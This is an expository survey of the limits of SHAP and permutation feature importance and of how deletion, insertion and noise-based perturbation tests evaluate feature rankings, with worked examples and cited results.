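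Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional scores a catch-22. Chen and colleagues reply that the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data. In their gene experiment, they also found a faster way to be true to the data. Their sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, so they fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over the group. Marginal scores for the elastic net recovered the true genes about as well as conditional scores for the sparse model. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

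This reply seems right about $x_1 - x_2$, where a reader who knows which score the analyst computed will not be misled. But it doesn't help with the product model, because the features are independent and both kinds of replacement give the same uninformative scores. Chen and colleagues' experiments also used only linear models.

### What a score reveals about behaviour near one row

A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of local attribution methods, those that are both *complete* and *linear*, cannot reliably answer such questions. Completeness means that the attribution scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each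 feature gets the attribution score it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear when features are correlated, because it passes credit between them, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

Suppose three models use income as their only feature, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand dollars, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. All three models predict 0.5 for incomes between 40 and 60 thousand. Outside that range, the first also predicts 0.5, the second predicts 0 and the third predicts 1. Their average predictions are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so the applicant's SHAP scores for income are 0, 0.4 and −0.4, even though a small raise would not change any of the three predictions. The scores differ because completeness requires each one to equal the applicant's prediction minus the model's average prediction, and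 that average depends on people whose incomes are far from the applicant's.

The general theorem assumes that the feature takes a continuous range of values, with some of the reference data outside the interval of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and their scores do reveal the behaviour. Tree ensembles, which predict in flat steps, also fall outside the theorem as stated, although the income example works with steps.

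Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the row and any score, some model has both. If a rule uses the score to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with income, its lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

That is a worst-case result and would matter little if the unfavourable models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, under a mild condition on the reference data, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the draws. They then trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and tested how well SHAP could identify the direction of a feature's local effect and whether the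 prediction was sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case, while simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better.

One suggested test is to change a feature many times and record the model's predictions. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

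Bilodeau and colleagues distinguish their setting from global methods, and their theorem applies only in part to global scores. The mean absolute SHAP scores of the three income models are 0, 0.16 and 0.16, so the global score separates the model that ignores income from the two that use it. It can do this because incomes far from one applicant's are close to another's, and the average includes both applicants. But the global score cannot be used to tell how the model behaves near an income of 50, or whether higher incomes help, since the second and third models have the same score and opposite predictions for most people.

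With several correlated features this argument breaks down, because some of the rows that marginal replacement creates are not close to anybody's.

### When a low-ranked feature can be discarded

Analysts often drop the features at the bottom of a SHAP ranking. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) studied whether a low score justifies this. They define a feature as safe to discard if any two rows that agree on all other features get the same prediction. In their counterexample, the values of two features in the data form a ring. The prediction depends on the first feature, but that feature's marginal SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring.

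A table with four equally common rows can do the same. Let the model be $f = x_1(4x_2^2 - 1)$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | SHAP of $x_1$ | SHAP of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On every real row the prediction is $-x_1$. In the first row, marginal replacement combines $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2$ values from other rows. Half of these values are 0, giving a prediction of −1, and half are 1 or −1, giving a prediction of 3. The average is 1, so revealing $x_1$ first raises the average prediction from 0 to 1. Revealing it second, when $x_2 = 0$ is already known, lowers the prediction from 0 to −1, so the two contributions cancel. The global scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which reverses the correct order if the question is which column the predictions on this table depend on. Conditional SHAP gives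 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

The model's use of $x_1$ is hidden in combinations that never occur, such as $(1, 1)$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose including those combinations in the average by shuffling every column independently, computing SHAP on the shuffled table and averaging the absolute values. Shuffling the example gives nine possible combinations, and both features now score 0.5, so $x_1$ no longer appears safe to discard.

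Their first theorem covers scores of exactly zero. A feature's SHAP value is 0 at every combination of values that the columns allow if and only if the model does not depend on that feature at any of those combinations. The proof writes the SHAP value as a weighted average of predictions with the feature known, minus a weighted average with it unknown. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the difference is always 0, the first cannot either. The researchers then show that the model can be reconstructed from the first average without reintroducing the feature.

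A second theorem allows for small scores. If a model's predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the feature's score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over shuffled rows. The factor $d^2$ makes this a weak guarantee. A constant prediction of 0.5 always has a mean squared gap of 0.25 or less, so with ten features the bound adds information only when the score is below 0.0025. With a hundred features the score must be below 0.000025. The average also runs over shuffled rows, and if real combinations are rare among them, the gap on real rows could be larger.

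A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP scores even if they approximate the exact Shapley values poorly. This is useful because most proofs concern exact values, which analysts can rarely compute.

A low score on shuffled data can justify dropping a feature, but a high score doesn't show that real predictions require it. In the four-row table, $x_2$ keeps a score of 0.5 after shuffling, although predictions on real rows can always be made without it. Likewise, both columns in $x_1 - x_2$ keep their scores of 0.80. Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend their result for people who already use SHAP to remove features. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this purpose.

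Permutation importance supports the opposite kind of inference. König and colleagues prove that if a feature's score is nonzero, the model's predictions change with the feature, and the feature is statistically related to the outcome or to the other features. If the score is nonzero in the conditional version, which holds all other features constant, the feature carries information about the outcome beyond what the others contain. A zero score does not show that the model ignores the feature, as the door-number example illustrated. These results apply to population values, and an estimate from a finite table will rarely be exactly zero even for a feature that the model ignores.

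### Irrelevant features with nonzero scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge Shapley values by a logical definition of relevance. They look for minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction when fixed at their current values, where minimal means that dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

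One of their examples has three yes/no features. The classifier outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. For the row $(1, 0, 1)$, the first two values guarantee an output of 0, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. $x_3$ has a nonzero score because knowing that $x_3 = 1$ raises the average output as long as $x_1$ is unknown.

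Here $x_3$ at least ranks last. For other classifiers, Huang and Marques-Silva found relevant features with a score of 0 and irrelevant features that ranked above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes/no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the method's origin in game theory, where any group of players may form a coalition, whereas some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction.

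A defender of Shapley values can answer, much as Chen and colleagues answered Kumar and colleagues, that the score measures how far a feature shifts the average prediction, and that its definition does not require a score of zero for a feature outside every guaranteeing set. That is correct, but it also means that a positive score does not show that the prediction depended on the feature.

The objection is much weaker for global rankings. In the three-feature classifier, $x_3$ decides the output in the half of the rows where $x_1 = 0$. The absolute scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, averaged over all eight rows, are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25, and the tie between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is reasonable. If a feature is irrelevant in every row, changing it never changes the output, so its marginal score is 0. If it is relevant in some row, its global score is positive by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' first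 theorem, because equally likely inputs cover every combination. Global scores therefore avoid the mistakes about zero. Two features that both matter somewhere might still appear in a questionable order, but relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it gives no order to check the ranking against. None of this holds when some combinations never occur, as the four-row table shows.

### One ranking for many models

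All these results concern a single fixed model. A scientist or regulator may instead want a ranking that holds after the model is retrained. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model's own scores, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features.

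Suppose two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders. A ranking that orders every pair of features must put either income or debt first, so if it stays the same for both models, it contradicts one model. A ranking can avoid this by leaving some pairs unordered. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging mean absolute SHAP over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate.

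The argument is valid, but its premise that good models disagree about the order already contains most of the conclusion. The researchers derive this premise from symmetry between the correlated features and estimate how lopsided the scores become for different kinds of model. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Lean cannot verify that the axioms describe real training, and one axiom makes a feature's importance proportional to how often the model uses it. The preprint also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, when SHAP satisfies both.

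### How often the bad cases occur

A counterexample shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their ring with an optimisation program that searched for a function with the required zeros, and no training algorithm aims for such a function. Huang and Marques-Silva say the failures they describe are not at all uncommon, but their evidence comes from yes/no functions with uniformly distributed inputs, which may be very different from a model trained on census data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of the affected functions to future research. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an average-case theorem, but for models drawn from a bell curve rather than produced by training.

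In most of these cases, we don't know how trained models behave on combinations of feature values absent from their data. The training loss barely constrains this behaviour, and it differs between a neural network and a forest, so only experiments on trained models can measure it. How often counterexamples occur matters less to an auditor facing a developer with something to hide. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the artificial rows KernelSHAP creates, which makes the explanations look fair. With such a developer, the existence of one counterexample is enough reason not to accept a low SHAP rank as proof that the model ignores a protected attribute.

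## How a deletion test works

A *deletion test* perturbs a trained model's features in ranked order and records how quickly the model's behaviour changes. If the ranking is right, replacing the top few features should change the behaviour a lot, and replacing the bottom few should hardly change it. The test needs no known correct ranking or retraining, and it can measure behaviour that the theorems do not settle. It began in image recognition as *pixel-flipping*, and analysts must adapt it in several ways to test a global ranking of columns.

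### Flipping pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed LRP, a local attribution method for neural networks. LRP divides the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. To check the shares, the researchers used a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped its colour. They flipped pixels in order of their shares and averaged the network's prediction for the correct digit over 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

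The prediction fell sharply when Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and very slowly when they started with pixels that scored near zero. Some of the highest-scoring pixels were blank background, such as the gaps on the left side of a three, which are evidence that it isn't an eight. Flipping the top pixels turned threes into eights. People asked to mark the important pixels might well have marked only the ink, so their marks would have been a poor standard for judging the scores. Bach and colleagues concede that digits mildly favour their method, partly because networks learn digits well.

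Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most important block, and summarised the result as the *area over the perturbation curve*:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

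Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A larger area means the output fell faster. The researchers replaced 100 blocks, or 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. They also tested a random order for comparison. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. A simpler method, which scores pixels by how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in them, did worse than random order on one collection.

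### A steep fall with the picture almost intact

A later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), used pixel-flipping to compare LRP with two other local methods on the image-recognition networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. *Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. *Integrated Gradients* moves in small steps from a reference image to the actual one and adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. The researchers filled removed pixels by inpainting, which avoids obvious visual artefacts.

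All three methods lowered the output much faster than random order did. The curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at first and then stalled. By the review's rule that a faster fall means a more faithful explanation, Integrated Gradients would be the most faithful in the early part of the test. But Samek and colleagues found that after they flipped 10% of the pixels in a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, the output had lost most of its value although the dog was still plainly visible.

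They conclude that Integrated Gradients had produced an *adversarial example*, an image whose visible content clearly doesn't match the network's output. An image for VGG-16 has about 50,000 pixels, and many small effects can add up to a large change in the output. Integrated Gradients picks out the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, so changing them lowers the output quickly. But these pixels don't cover the whole pattern the network recognises as a dog, and the rest remains in the image and keeps the output from falling further. Occlusion and LRP removed the pattern more steadily, until no evidence for the class was left.

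This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients was wrong about the network. The output did depend on those pixels, much as the model $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_1$ even though it always predicts zero on real rows. The researchers could see the problem only because people can recognise a dog. An analyst who replaces three values in a row of blood tests can't tell at a glance whether the row still looks like an ill patient's.

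### From images to tables

A pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so pixel-flipping uses a different order for each image. A column such as age means the same thing in every row, which makes it possible to test a single order for the whole table:

1. Rank the features using one part of the data, and keep other rows for the test.
2. Choose a replacement value for each column, such as its mean, its median or a value from another row.
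3. Replace the top-ranked column in every test row and run the model. Keep it replaced, replace the second column too, and continue down the ranking until every column has been replaced.
4. After each replacement, record the change in the predictions or the model's error.
5. Plot these records against the number of replaced columns and compute the area under the curve.
6. Repeat the last three steps with random orders.

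If $x_i^{(k)}$ is row $i$ with the top $k$ columns replaced, the two quantities to record over $m$ rows are

$$D_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x_i) - f(x_i^{(k)})\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(k)})\big)$$

The first quantity needs no outcome labels, and it uses the squared change so that rises and falls don't cancel. Both quantities usually rise as the columns lose their original values, so a larger area is better. In pixel-flipping, the output falls instead, so a smaller area is better, as in the definition in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025).

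The third step must use one order for all rows to test a global ranking. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for tables that sorts the features separately in each row, and also reports tests with a single global order. The row-by-row version tests local attributions. In the three-feature model $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$, the row $(1, -1, 2)$ has SHAP values of 2, −1 and 3. A separate order for this row would replace $x_3$ first and change the prediction by 3, while the global SHAP ranking replaces $x_1$ first and changes it by 2. A row-by-row order can therefore produce a steeper curve, but that curve doesn't test whether the global ranking is right.

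Many models receive a categorical feature, such as occupation, as a group of yes/no columns, one for each category. Replacing these columns separately could give a person two occupations or none. Hameed and colleagues therefore add up the scores within each group, rank the group as one feature and replace it with a valid category.

Some researchers add two checks to the deletion test. They train a second model on shuffled labels. If the original model's performance drops below the second model's, they suspect off-distribution inputs are responsible. They also add columns of random numbers before training, and treat any real feature that ranks below the best random column as probably unimportant.

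### Two curves for the three-feature model

The three-feature model has two competing rankings. Mean absolute SHAP gives the order $x_1, x_3, x_2$, and permutation importance gives $x_1, x_2, x_3$. The true outcome is $2x_1 + x_2$, and every column has a mean of 0, so replacing a column by its mean deletes its term from the prediction. The results are:

| Columns replaced | Squared change, SHAP order | Squared change, permutation order | Squared error, SHAP order | Squared error, permutation order |
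|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| first | 4 | 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| first two | 6.25 | 5 | 4 | 7.25 |
| all three | 7.25 | 7.25 | 5 | 5 |

Both orders start with $x_1$ and end with every column replaced, so their results differ only after the second replacement. At that point the SHAP order has changed the predictions more, because $x_3$ has a larger weight in the model than $x_2$. But the permutation order has left the predictions less accurate, because replacing $x_3$ in the SHAP order removes a spurious term and lowers the error from 6.25 to 4.

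Each ranking does better on the test based on the same definition of importance. An analyst who reported only one of the two tests would make the ranking that did worse on it look faulty.

Trained models can also become more accurate when information is removed from their inputs. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) describes a neural network for the Adult table whose accuracy at first rose as the researchers obscured features. They then measured how often the model's new predictions matched its original predictions instead of the true labels. This change moved hours per week, native country, capital gains and capital losses down the ranking, below occupation and marital status.

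### Comparison with random orders

The earlier the change comes compared with a random order, the stronger the evidence for the ranking. A large change at the end of the curve is not evidence for the ranking, because every order ends at the same point, where all columns have lost their original values.

In the three-feature model, the average over random orders is a straight line from the first record to the last. Its values are 0, 2.42, 4.83 and 7.25 for the squared change, and 2.25, 3.17, 4.08 and 5 for the squared error. The SHAP order has an area of 3.0 above the line in both tests. The permutation order has an area of 1.75 above it for the squared change and 6.25 for the squared error.

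In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) recommend measuring the area relative to a straight line when the model predicts a quantity such as a house price. In image recognition, the output for a class often falls to nearly zero, but a predicted price has no such natural floor. They prove that random orders have an average area of zero relative to the line if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate functions of each feature. When features interact, the average can differ from zero, so the analyst has to run the random orders to find it.

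These runs also provide a significance test. The analyst draws 999 random orders, computes the area for each, and counts the number $b$ that do at least as well as the ranking. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{1000}$$

For 12 columns, the test takes about 11,000 passes through the test rows, because all orders share the same start and end points. With only three columns there are six possible orders, so even a perfect ranking can't get a p-value below $1/6$. On squared error, the SHAP order ranks third of the six. One of the orders ahead of it, $x_2, x_1, x_3$, puts the wrong feature first.

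A ranking can beat random orders without being very accurate. If a table has 100 columns and one dominates the model, only one random order in 100 puts that column first, so a ranking that gets the dominant column right and guesses the rest would have a p-value of about 0.01 or less. Testing two rankings against each other is more demanding. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a new image method with nine others and corrects the p-values for the number of comparisons. On one network, all nine differences in the deletion score were significant. An analyst could similarly compare two global rankings by the changes they produce in each row.

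Lee and colleagues' significance test checks whether perturbing a feature raises the model's loss. They applied it to a model that predicts the severity of an eye disease from a virus's genes, testing 1,093 genetic regions and groups of regions. Of these, 242 had p-values below 0.05, and 107 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The test identifies features that the model needs for its accuracy, but it doesn't test their order, so the result would equally support two rankings that put those 107 in opposite orders.

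### Features that work together

A deletion test can also give a sensible ranking a poor score. Suppose a model gives 1 point for having both a degree and a managerial job, and 0.6 points for long working hours. An applicant with all three features scores 1.6. If the replacement value is "no", the Shapley values are 0.5 for the degree, 0.5 for the job and 0.6 for the hours. The table shows the model's output as features are deleted, and the average includes the starting value of 1.6. A lower average is better, as in pixel-flipping.

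| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, degree, job (Shapley values) | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.65 |
| Degree, job, hours (effect of removing each alone) | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 |
| Degree, hours, job (best possible) | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.55 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.73, 0.20, 0 | 0.63 |
| Straight line | 1.07, 0.53, 0 | 0.80 |

The Shapley order does slightly worse than the average random order. But every possible order beats the straight line, so an analyst who used the line instead of random orders would conclude that any ranking of these features was good. The best order puts the degree first and the job last, although the two play the same part in the model. Once the degree is removed, the job contributes nothing, so it no longer matters when the job is removed. A perfect score therefore requires a ranking that few people would accept as a description of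 the model.

Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value gives the best possible order for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression, but not for models in general. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends using the best order, found by brute-force search, as a second reference alongside random order. This is feasible for a small table. Twelve columns have about 479 million orders, but each altered record depends only on which columns the analyst has replaced, not on the order of replacement. There are 4,096 such sets, so the analyst can find the exact best order and its score.

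### Starting from the bottom

The test can also run in reverse, replacing the least important column first. A good ranking should then produce a curve that stays flat for as long as possible. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compares removing pixels from highest score to lowest, in random order, and from lowest to highest. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first lowered the output fastest, as it should if the scores are informative.

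Removing the lowest-ranked features first is a more direct check for someone who wants to drop features. In the three-feature model, removing $x_2$, which ranks lowest by SHAP, changes the predictions by a mean square of 1, while removing $x_3$, which ranks lowest by permutation importance, changes them by 2.25. The result is again the opposite for squared error, which rises from 2.25 to 3.25 when $x_2$ is removed and falls to 0 when $x_3$ is removed.

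For this model, measuring the squared change when features are removed from the bottom of the ranking adds no new information. The features are independent and their effects add up, so the change from removing the bottom feature is the total of 7.25 minus the change from removing the top two. When features can substitute for one another, the two directions give different information. In the earlier model, where either a degree or a managerial job is enough for 0.8 and long hours add 0.2, removing features from the top of the Shapley ranking leaves outputs of 1, 0.2 and 0, while removing them from the bottom leaves 0.8, 0.8 and 0. Only the second curve shows that a single feature can produce most of the prediction.

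An *insertion test* starts with all features replaced and restores them from the top of the ranking down. It passes through the same rows as removal from the bottom up, but in the opposite direction. Hama and colleagues show that the area between the curves for an order and its reverse averages zero over random orders, even when features interact, so it avoids the weakness of the straight line.

### When the test repeats the method

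In a simpler test, the analyst removes one feature at a time, restoring each before removing the next. The analyst then computes a rank correlation between the importance scores and the resulting changes, which is 1 if both put the features in the same order. In the three-feature model, the squared changes are 4, 1 and 2.25, so the SHAP ranking has a correlation of 1 and the permutation ranking 0.5. If the analyst records the change in error instead, the changes are 4, 1 and −2.25, and the two correlations swap.

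This test shows how a perturbation test can be circular. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that occlusion must get a correlation of 1, because it defines a feature's importance as the change in output when that feature is removed. The same applies to a global ranking. If the test shuffles one column at a time and records the rise in error, it recomputes permutation importance, which therefore gets a perfect score whatever the model.

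Cumulative removal is less circular, because a method based on single removals is guaranteed the best result only at the first step. In the example with the degree and the job, the order based on single removals has the best possible first step but the worst average of all six orders. Researchers can still design an order to score well on the cumulative test, however. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) proposes finding such an order directly, without computing importance scores first.

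Zhou and Shah searched for the word order that scores best on a deletion test of a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Their search builds the order one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial orders at each step. The score is how far the model's output falls on average as words are removed, minus how far it falls short of the original on average as words are added back. The search scored 0.72. LIME, the best existing method they tried, scored 0.65, while SHAP scored 0.58 and random importance scores got about 0.01. They ask why anyone who accepts the measure would use a method that doesn't optimise it.

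One answer is that a measure can stop being informative once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found little. Their search also did well on average across several other measures and was competitive on tests with known answers. However, these results come from one sentiment model, and some of the other measures also rely on deleting words. The best order for the degree and the job is another reason for caution, because it gets its perfect score by separating two features with identical roles. Zhou and Shah also note that for any explanation method, someone can invent a measure that ranks it first, for example by scoring every explanation on how close it is to the one that method gives.

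Circularity affects some methods more than others. Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that their test gave LRP no artificial advantage, because LRP divides up the output without perturbing the image. That argument doesn't apply to permutation importance or SHAP, because both replace features. A circular test can still be a useful check on their calculations. For example, if KernelSHAP has sampled too few subsets to estimate its scores well, its ranking may fail even a test that uses the same replacement values. Passing the test shows only that the ranking describes this kind of replacement, so a reader who cares about another kind needs another test.

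A more general remedy is to use a different replacement value in the test from the one in the explanation. Hameed and colleagues vary the two separately for this reason. The choice can decide the result, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show with three local methods on handwritten digits. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Replacement by random noise | Replacement by blurring |
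|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP goes from last place to first. On a set of chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing among common settings for the replacement, the number of pixels removed at each step and the scaling of the scores. They suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. Across four image datasets, the average ranks were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for saliency, where 0 is best. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. Averaging also leaves some room for manipulation, because somebody has to decide which settings are reasonable.

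In the three-feature model, a different replacement value doesn't change which order scores higher on either test. If the analyst shuffles each column instead of using its mean, every squared change in the prediction doubles, and the SHAP order still has the larger area. The squared error becomes 10.25, 10.25 and 12.25 in SHAP order, and 10.25, 12.25 and 12.25 in permutation order, so the permutation order still scores higher on error. The result reverses only when the analyst switches between recording prediction changes and recording errors. Averaging ranks over several replacement values is therefore reasonable, but averaging them over predictions and errors would mix two meanings of importance, so an analyst should report those two curves separately.

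## Perturbation experiments on tabular models

In 2022, Hameed and colleagues ran deletion tests on tabular data to measure how much the results depend on the replacement values. They used one synthetic dataset and four public ones: Adult, German credit applicants, e-mails labelled as spam or not, and Human Activity Recognition (HAR), which has 561 smartphone-sensor measurements labelled with what the phone's owner was doing. They trained a two-layer neural network on each dataset and explained its predictions with KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks. They tested deleting features in a separate order for each row and in one global order based on mean absolute attributions.

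These explanation methods compare a row with *reference values* that stand in for missing features, and the deletion test also needs replacement values. Hameed and colleagues varied the two independently. The reference values were the column medians, a sample of 50 training rows, a sample of 50 rows from the class the model had not predicted, or the five training rows most similar to the one being explained. The replacement values were the column median, a value drawn from another row, or the most distant value in the column.

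### A fall that is too steep

Replacing values with the most distant ones gave the steepest curves. On the synthetic table, the network's performance collapsed within the first 15% of replacements. This is weaker evidence for the ranking than the usual reading suggests, because distant values do more than remove information. Suppose half the people in a table have more than 12 years of education, and a model that predicts a high income for exactly those people is always right. Drawing education values from other rows leaves about half of the predictions right. Moving each value to the far end of the scale makes every prediction wrong, because the best-educated people now appear to have no schooling and the least-educated appear to have the most.

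Hameed and colleagues proposed the shuffled-label and random-column checks to guard against such cases. On the plot, a horizontal line marks the performance of the network trained on shuffled labels, and a vertical line marks the rank of the best of four random columns. The curve for a random order is a third reference. A curve is suspect if it drops below the horizontal line to the left of the vertical one, and they measured the area of that drop. For global orders, this area averaged 0.003 with medians, 0.004 with values from other rows and 0.012 with the most distant values. Separate orders for each row gave 0.007, 0.008 and 0.024.

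The horizontal line is a weak check for unrealistic rows, because a replacement can create them while keeping performance above the line. On Adult, the curves for the most distant values did not always cross it, probably because more than half of Adult's columns are categorical, for which the "most distant" value was a random different category. The position of the vertical line depends on how the analyst treats categories. Replacing each category's yes/no column separately made the curves noisier and moved the line left, leaving less of the curve to interpret.

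The reference values had a large effect on separate orders and a small one on global orders. The table gives the average area between the random curve and the curve for the ranking, where a larger area is better:

| Reference values in the explanation | Separate order for each row | One global order |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar rows | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Column medians | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Sample of training rows | 0.195 | 0.111 |
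| Rows from the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The best reference values scored six times as high as the worst when each row had its own feature order, but three of the four choices nearly tied with a single global order. Averaging over rows probably removes much of the noise that poor reference values add to each row's scores, which would also explain why the two weakest choices did better with a global order than with separate ones. The figures have no error bars and include the tests with the most distant values, so the gaps between the top three global results don't show which is best.

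### Noise instead of removal

A milder perturbation is to add random noise to a feature, which leaves some of its information in place. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software benchmark for explanations of tabular models, included two measures of this kind. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average change in the prediction after adding noise to the top $k$ features, and the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) is the average change after adding noise to all the others:

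$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x^{[k]})\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x^{[-k]})\big|$$

Here $x^{[k]}$ is the row with noise on the top $k$ features and $x^{[-k]}$ is the row with noise on the rest. *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024) states that a faithful explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. The benchmark ranks the features separately for each row and averages the results, but the formulas also work with one global ranking.

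In the three-feature model $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$, with noise of standard deviation 1 and $k = 2$, the mean absolute SHAP order has a PGI of 1.99 and a PGU of 0.80, compared with 1.78 and 1.20 for the permutation order. The SHAP order scores better on both measures, as it did on the squared change in the deletion test, because neither measure uses the true outcome.

PGI also depends on the size of the noise. Rawal and colleagues considered a model that outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and never uses $x_2$. For the row $(2, 2)$, PGI did not clearly score the correct explanation, which ranks $x_1$ first, higher than one that ranks $x_2$ first, and it stayed unstable even with wide perturbations. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would move $x_1$ below zero about three times in 100,000, so both explanations would score almost 0. With a standard deviation of 2, $x_1$ would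 fall below zero 16% of the time. Averaging over a whole table reduces this problem because some rows lie close to the threshold.

### An exact version for trees

Software usually estimates PGI by drawing the noise many times. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, avoid the sampling for tree ensembles by squaring the change:

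$$\text{PGI}^2_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x) - f(x^{[k]})\big)^2$$

The square makes an exact calculation possible in three steps:

1. An ensemble's prediction is a sum of leaf values, one from each tree.
2. Squaring the sum produces products of pairs of leaves, so the average requires only the probability that the noisy row reaches both leaves of each pair.
3. A leaf corresponds to a set of intervals, such as an age between 30 and 50 and more than 12 years of education. The noise is independent across features, so the probability is a product with one factor per feature, and each factor follows from the known distribution of the noise.

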